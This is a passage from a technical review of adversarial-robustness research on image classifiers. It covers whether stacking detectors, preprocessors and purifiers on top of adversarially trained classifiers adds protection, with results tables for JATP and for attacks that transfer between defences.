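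Whenever a detector flags the input, the rejection logit is larger than all the others, provided the highest $F_i$ is positive. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary attack that aims for any wrong class except rejection. On CIFAR-10, the required change rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

One reason for the small increase is that the detectors had similar weaknesses. Adversarial examples made against either of two detectors fooled the third 92% to 96% of the time, so the third added little. Examples made against the third fooled the other two only 18% to 21% of the time.

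A linear example shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose two detectors each require a change of length $d$, in directions separated by an angle $\theta$. The shortest change that fools both has length

$$\frac{d}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

If the same direction of change to the input fools both detectors, the second adds no protection. If the two directions are 90 degrees apart, the attacker needs 1.41 times the change that would fool one detector, and at 120 degrees twice as much. Fooling one detector rules out fooling the other only when the directions are exactly opposite. Combining defences with unrelated weaknesses therefore helps, but much less than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

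*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more defences. It found that two or three image transformations could not stop every kind of attack, but that a large and varied set could stop more of them. The method trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their predictions, for instance by vote. In the linear example, $k$ defences with unrelated weaknesses would force the attacker to make a change $\sqrt{k}$ times as large, so 16 classifiers would give a factor of four. A majority vote gives less, because the attacker needs to fool only about half of the classifiers. Classifiers that learn the same task also tend to share weaknesses, which reduces the gain further.

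### Preprocessing in front of a robust classifier

The more practical question is whether a preprocessor helps a classifier that is already robust. Athalye and colleagues tested two such combinations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031:

| Preprocessor | Preprocessor alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0% | 47% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 9% | 47% | No better than adversarial training alone |

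The thermometer encoding paper had reported 50% for the encoding alone and 80% for the combination, but its adversarial training used a weak attack. Parametric Noise Injection similarly reduced the benefit of adversarial training.

A preprocessor can also weaken a classifier that was adversarially trained. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three trained denoisers, including HGD, in front of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. All three made the networks much less robust against attackers who knew about the denoisers.

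The denoisers had learned from adversarial examples made against the classifier alone, not from attacks on the denoisers themselves. In one experiment, the attacker used the preprocessor to make the perturbation about two and a half times as large, increasing the average $L_1$ distance from the original image from 7.51 to 18.68. The classifier, trained to handle perturbations only up to 8/255, then received larger ones.

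### Training against attacks on the whole pipeline

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train the preprocessor against attacks on the full pipeline. Their method, JATP, repeats three steps:

1. Find a perturbation within 8/255 that greatly changes the classifier's internal values when the image passes through both parts.
2. Run the attacked image through the preprocessor and the classifier, and compute the loss.
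3. Update the preprocessor and leave the classifier's weights fixed.

The loss rewards correct classification and also keeps the processed image close to the original:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + 3\,\|g(x+\delta) - x\|_2$$

where $g$ is the preprocessor. They trained every preprocessor with a TRADES classifier, then also placed each one in front of a classifier with ordinary PGD training. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

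| Preprocessor | TRADES classifier, AutoAttack | PGD-trained classifier, PGD | PGD-trained classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 43.3% | 82.4% |
| APE-G | 16.4% | 27.4% | 82.5% |
| HGD | 17.4% | 7.9% | 82.6% |
| NRP | 18.5% | 13.7% | 82.4% |
| JATP | 43.3% | 41.7% | 83.7% |

HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, cut a robust classifier's accuracy by more than half. The true accuracy may be even lower than AutoAttack measured, because PGD reduced the accuracy of HGD with the TRADES classifier to 13.8%, and AutoAttack should have been able to match that. JATP recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but both classifiers were still slightly less robust with it than with no preprocessor. Its only gain in the table is about one point of clean accuracy.

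In another version, Zhou and colleagues trained the preprocessor and a classifier together, then used the preprocessor with three other robust classifiers. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.3% to 43.9% on one and fell slightly on the other two. Training both parts together against attacks on the whole system amounts to adversarial training of a larger network, so a developer would have to compare the combined system with a single classifier of the same total size to show that the preprocessor is useful.

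### Weaknesses that defences share

Defences in the same family can also share weaknesses. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested this by building adversarial examples on one defence and trying them unchanged on others. For purifiers, the attacker used a small diffusion model with three denoising steps and averaged gradients over five random draws. The classifier was always the same ordinary ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget was 4/255.

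| Target | Success of PGD on the classifier alone | Success of the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| SSNI, another diffusion purifier | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The study's average success rate of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. Switching at random between these purifiers would therefore add little protection, since one adversarial example often defeats several of them. However, the success rate depends on which defence the examples were made against. Those made against a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure.

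Attacks transferred less between adversarially trained classifiers. PGD examples made on one of four such ImageNet networks fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% when PGD attacked each network directly. Transfer was more successful between closely related defences. In a question-answering system built on LLaVA, examples made against the hardened image encoder FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time against Sim-CLIP, almost as often as a direct attack on Sim-CLIP (12.8%).

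These results are evidence against combining several purifiers, but they do not show whether a purifier could help an adversarially trained classifier. The study did not test transfer between families, and all its purifiers protected an ordinary network.

### When a combination could help

Combining defences is most likely to help when the attacker cannot adapt to the combination, as in the 2017 competition. Against a white-box attacker, the defences would need weaknesses that a single perturbation cannot easily exploit at once. The preprocessor must also not enlarge perturbations or weaken the attack used in training. Alternatively, one defence might cover a different kind of attack from the other, as when a patch defence is placed in front of a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Feature squeezing followed a similar plan, but neither of its parts was strong enough on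 its own.

Dziedzic and Krishnan's combination of fixed noise and adversarial training remains the most promising example, because it did better than adversarial training alone even when the attack accounted for the noise.

A convincing experiment would measure the full system's robustness, then remove one defence at a time and measure again. If the defences were trained together, the remaining ones should be retrained after each removal, because they may depend on the missing one. Each version of the system needs its own adaptive attack. With one fixed attack, a defence that only hides gradients would look useful, because the attack would work better once that defence was removed. Even evaluations meant to be adaptive can miss successful attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues found, so the attack on the full system needs at least as much effort as the attacks on its parts.

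The tester should also try adversarial examples from the reduced versions on the full system, because a simpler version may give better gradients. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image, so an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. To show that the defences add up, the full system would have to be more robust than its strongest part by more than the usual variation between training runs, at similar clean accuracy and with the same total computation.
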